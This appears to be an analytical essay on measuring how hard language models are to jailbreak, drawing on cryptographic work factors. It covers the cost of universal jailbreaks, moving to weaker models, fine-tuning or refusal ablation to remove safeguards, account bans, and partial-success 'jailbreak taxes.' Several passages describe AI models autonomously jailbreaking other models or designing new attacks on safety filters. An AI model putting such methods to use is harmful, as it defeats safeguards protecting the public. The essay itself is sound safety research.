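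Even the adaptive programs missed some attacks. On a subset of the tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time. Hundreds of people took part, however, so the two rates don't reflect equal effort.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and tested only whether each defence held, deliberately not measuring how much effort each break took. Their results therefore show how misleading a low ASR can be, but do not provide a work factor to replace it. The researchers do say that a defence breakable in 24 hours by a cluster of graphics processors has nothing like the hardness that cryptographers rely on.

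Ratings for ciphers and language models both rest on the best known attack, but AES has a longer public record and a much larger margin. Researchers have attacked the same published algorithm for more than two decades, and their best attack on the full cipher reduces the work factor by only about two bits out of 128. Adding many-shot examples to Best-of-N reduced it by almost five bits out of about 13 within a single paper. Language models also have little time to build up a record, since each new release starts with almost no history of failed attacks.

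### What a failed attack can prove

More testing can't fully close this gap. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. A year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet.

One jailbreak costing $14,200 or less can refute the claim that a model costs more than that to break, but no evidence can refute the claim that a cheaper jailbreak exists. Herley gives the example of a password of six lower-case letters, which he had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience doesn't refute the claim that the password is insecure, because someone could still guess it next week.

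Herley thinks this asymmetry makes security advice accumulate. A new attack can justify adding a protection, but no observation can justify removing one, so organisations keep old measures and have no sound way to rank them. The same could happen to a chatbot with several layers of filters. A developer who removes a filter and sees no new attacks hasn't shown that it was useless.

A work factor avoids part of the problem if it comes with a budget and a deadline. Herley's argument applies to predictions with no end date, such as "someone will break this model", which can never be proved wrong. The prediction "someone will break this model for less than $10,000 by June" would be wrong if nobody did so by then. A company that made the opposite prediction, and invited skilled people to prove it wrong, would learn something whether or not they succeeded.

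However, the limits don't solve the problem of ranking defences. Herley classes statements of the form "security is improved if you do X" as unfalsifiable. If a filter raises the cost of every tested attack from $50 to $500, the cheapest attack may still be an untested one that the filter doesn't affect.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of the same asymmetry. It compares security claims to scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which people improve by finding counterexamples. On this view, a new attack that lowers the work factor is a normal step towards a better estimate. This works well for AES, which stays the same while researchers attack it, but less well for a model that its developer will withdraw in a few months, unless testers can apply what they learned to the next one.

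### One search, many users

Cryptographers know that an attacker may spread the cost of preparation over many targets, as the Logjam attack did with shared primes. For a universal jailbreak this is the normal case. Let F be the fixed cost of finding the jailbreak, m the number of harmful answers that people get with it, and c the cost of each use. The average cost of an answer is

$$\frac{F}{m}+c$$

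With F at $5,000 and c at 10 cents, the average falls quickly.

| Harmful answers obtained (m) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per answer | $5,000.10 | $500.10 | $5.10 | $0.15 |

At 1,000 uses, the average cost of an answer is about a thousandth of the work factor. The finder pays all of the $5,000, while a person who copies the jailbreak from a public post pays 10 cents. F affects that person only in that it may have delayed the post.

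A company that runs its own model can keep m small by blocking jailbreaks quickly. If people use a jailbreak 100 times a day and the company blocks it after three days, m is 300 and the average cost is $16.77. If blocking it takes 30 days, m is 3,000 and the average cost is $1.77. Halving the time to a fix raises the first term of the formula as much as doubling the cost of finding the jailbreak, and may be much easier.

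How well this works depends on whether a fix blocks the technique or only the wording. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them. The techniques still worked on two of the four models. An attacker whose prompt is blocked may therefore need much less than F to produce a new version.

Automated attacks can also produce spare jailbreaks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) searches for prefixes that get a harmful question past a company's filters. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it once against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and obtained 135 such prefixes. Blocking one would leave 134, unless the fix targeted something they have in common.

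Some companies don't block even the exact wording of a known jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that had been posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every harmful request they tested and took about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek could still block it on its own service. But the model is open-weight, so the company can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and nothing limits m for those copies.

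### Going to another model

The ideal attacker in cryptography wants to read one particular message and has to break the cipher that protects it. Someone who wants instructions for a cyberattack can ask any model that knows enough. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users whom one model refuses can "shop around" for another. What matters for the harm is then the cheapest route among all models that are good enough:

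$$W_{\text{task}}=\min_{j:\,q_j\ge k} W_j$$

Here W_j is the work needed to get help from model j, q_j is that model's capability without its safeguards, and k is the capability the task requires. A developer who makes the strongest model harder to break changes W_task only if no model that takes less work reaches k.

Instead of jailbreaking a model, anyone who has its weights can fine-tune it on chosen examples until it stops refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computation. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 study that weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

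| Route | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Random search for a universal jailbreak, Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Random search for a universal jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Old public jailbreak, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 minutes |
| Two newly written jailbreaks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 and 150 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters | under $200 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 |

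The rows measure different things, and the two fine-tuning figures come from now-obsolete models. A larger model would take more computation to fine-tune. The dollar figures also exclude the labour of preparing examples and, for open weights, the hardware needed to run the finished model. Every route still costs much less than the thousands of dollars that FAR.AI gives as a minimum for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

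An attacker can remove a model's safeguards without damaging the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after their safeguards are removed. Fine-tuning sometimes made the answers worse, but refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, did not. Removing the safeguards exposed much greater dangerous abilities in larger models, so removing them becomes more useful to attackers as open-weight models improve.

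But the other model may not be good enough for the attack. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. According to Forkast, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack. An attacker who used Kimi K3 to avoid a US model's safeguards would have had a considerably less capable model.

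But a lower average doesn't rule out success. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can run it seven times has a better than even chance of at least one complete attack. Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of that rate, and defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

The protection is also temporary. ZURB's *The frontier just got cheap now your budget is the decision* reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones in late May. If that gap held for a dangerous ability, strong safeguards on the leading model would keep it from most attackers for about four months, though the gap could be longer or shorter for any particular ability.

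Cryptographers have the same problem, and they deal with it by separating the strength of a cipher from the security of the system that uses it. A thief who can't break AES may steal the password or bribe an employee, but nobody rates AES lower for that. Likewise, the work needed to jailbreak Fable 5 can be a sound measure of its robustness, as long as nobody reads it as the work needed to cause the harm. The two cases differ in degree, since stealing a password takes fresh work for each victim, while one copy of an unrestricted model can serve everyone who downloads it.

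### When skill is scarcer than computation

The number of operations is a good measure of the work in a key search because computation is nearly all an attacker needs. Jailbreaking also takes skill, and more computation doesn't always make up for a lack of it.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of skill by having language models attack one another. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would not refuse to take part. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four attacks that imitate human methods, including PAIR. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests.

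They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap between them is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Across most targets, the typical relationship between this gap and the success rate S was

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S}=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

The formula gives these success rates for three invented pairs.

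| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap (δ) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

All three attackers have the same number of tries, so the drop from 71% to 8% comes entirely from capability. A work factor in attempts or FLOP would be much lower for the first attacker than for the last, and means little unless the tester names the attacking model. A new release can also lower the work factor of every older model at once by giving attackers a better tool.

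Panfilov and colleagues use the formula to forecast that human attackers will become less effective. They assume that people score 89.8%, which gives a predicted success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%.

I would not rely on that forecast. An exam score is a poor measure of a person's talent for jailbreaking, and experts who had hours to work still broke some of the strongest models in 2026. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. The broader finding, that stronger models make better attackers and harder targets, has better support.

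General capability doesn't guarantee skill at attacking. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gave four reasoning models a written instruction to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one target on 90% of 70 requests. Qwen3 235B, also a large reasoning model, did so on only 13%. It often told the target its plan or confused its role with the target's.

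The person running such an attack needs almost no expertise, which is why Hagendorff and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a cheap activity open to non-experts. Their headline success rate of 97% overstates how easily this works on a given model, because it counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target succeeded. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the figure was 3%.

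AI agents can also design better attack methods, which reduces the computation an attack needs. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 published white-box attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that screens messages for other models. With equal computation, the best published attack got 48% of 40 dangerous requests past the filter, while the best methods from two separate runs by the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

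Finding those methods took little attack computation. Each run tried 100 ideas and used at most 10^15 FLOP per idea, or 10^17 FLOP in total. That is a third of the 3 × 10^17 FLOP that the researchers then allowed for a single attack in the final test. The 10^17 figure leaves out the agent's own computation, which may have been larger.

The agent mostly recombined known techniques and adjusted their settings. In a separate optimisation task, it did far worse when it started with only GCG instead of the full collection of techniques. The attacks also need the target's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could do the same to a closed model. It does show that attackers can increasingly rent an agent to supply the expert ingenuity that was once the expensive part of a new attack.

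Testers can sensibly report expert hours, messages and computation separately, but the prices of these resources are changing quickly, and jailbreak work factors lack the margin that keeps a cipher secure through such changes. If AI made expert attackers a thousand times cheaper, 40 hours of their work would cost what about two and a half minutes costs now.

### Account bans and rate limits

A closed model's developer controls access to it, which an attacker may find harder to get than computation. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can restrict its use. By contrast, a thief can try AES keys on a private computer without being observed.

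Suppose a company bans an account after b suspicious messages and a replacement account costs A dollars. If each message costs c, then N attempts cost about

$$N\left(c+\frac{A}{b}\right)$$

If c is a tenth of a cent, A is $5 and b is 20 messages, each attempt costs about 25 cents, nearly all of it for accounts. With these invented figures, the 250 attempts that Best-of-N needed for 50% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $63 per request, compared with 25 cents without the cost of accounts, and 10,000 attempts would cost about $2,500 instead of $10.

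A rate limit makes an attack slower rather than more expensive. If an account can send 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. The attacker can shorten this to ten days by running ten accounts at once, but a company may notice ten accounts that send similar scrambled text.

These measures mainly affect attacks that send many messages. ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 messages per request, so the same bans would add about a dollar to its cost. A search on a surrogate model sends nothing to the target until it is finished. Bans could therefore make repeated attempts impractical while barely affecting the cheapest attack. They also don't stop jailbreaks that the company's monitoring misses, or attacks on models that people run themselves.

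The effect of bans is hard to measure from outside the company. Companies often exempt official testers from bans, and a tester without an exemption would measure both how well the model resists misuse and how well the company detects it. Both matter to an attacker, so a developer could reasonably publish two figures, one with bans switched off and one with them on.

### Partial success

Unlike a recovered key, a jailbreak may succeed only in part, with an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the loss of accuracy and defined it as

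$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

A_0 is the model's accuracy without safeguards, and A_J is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

Grading real bomb-making instructions is difficult and dangerous, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then tried eight kinds of jailbreak on them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic problems to mention bombs and other forbidden subjects, which triggered the model's ordinary safeguards.

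Attacks that were about equally good at stopping refusals reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only a little, but PAIR cut accuracy on school mathematics by about nine-tenths. An attacker using PAIR would therefore need roughly ten times as many answers to get the same number of correct ones, and would still have to work out which were correct. Counting any answer as a success when calculating the work factor would greatly overstate PAIR's effectiveness.

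More recent models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology and other science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers rather than academic papers. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size among Llama models, perhaps because they used different attacks. In their version of PAIR, a separate model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the question, and a stronger target can't restore details lost in the rewriting. In the newer study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks instead hide the question in a cipher, which preserves every detail if the target can decode it. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

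The average of 7.7% also includes many jailbreaks that no longer get past Anthropic's filters. BPJ, the best of those that still do, got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filters and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Some complex ciphers also often evaded the filters, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues agree with Gleave that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making models less accurate.

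That advice is sound for single questions, but a small tax can still matter on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task 35% of the time. A tax of 7.7% lowers its accuracy per step to 83% and its chance of completing the task to 16%. The tax measured for Haiku 4.5 would lower that chance to below 1%.

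In early tests, jailbreaks reduced model performance more on questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. An attacker who can check each step and repeat the ones that fail would lose less performance than these tests measured.

A tester can account for this by including answer quality in the definition of success, for example by requiring answers at least 90% as accurate as those of an unrestricted model. Cryptographers have an exact formula for converting partial success into bits, but for jailbreaks the right threshold depends on what else the attacker could use. On all five question sets in the Anthropic study, Opus 4.6 was more accurate when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore have gained by jailbreaking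 Opus even if Sonnet had answered freely.
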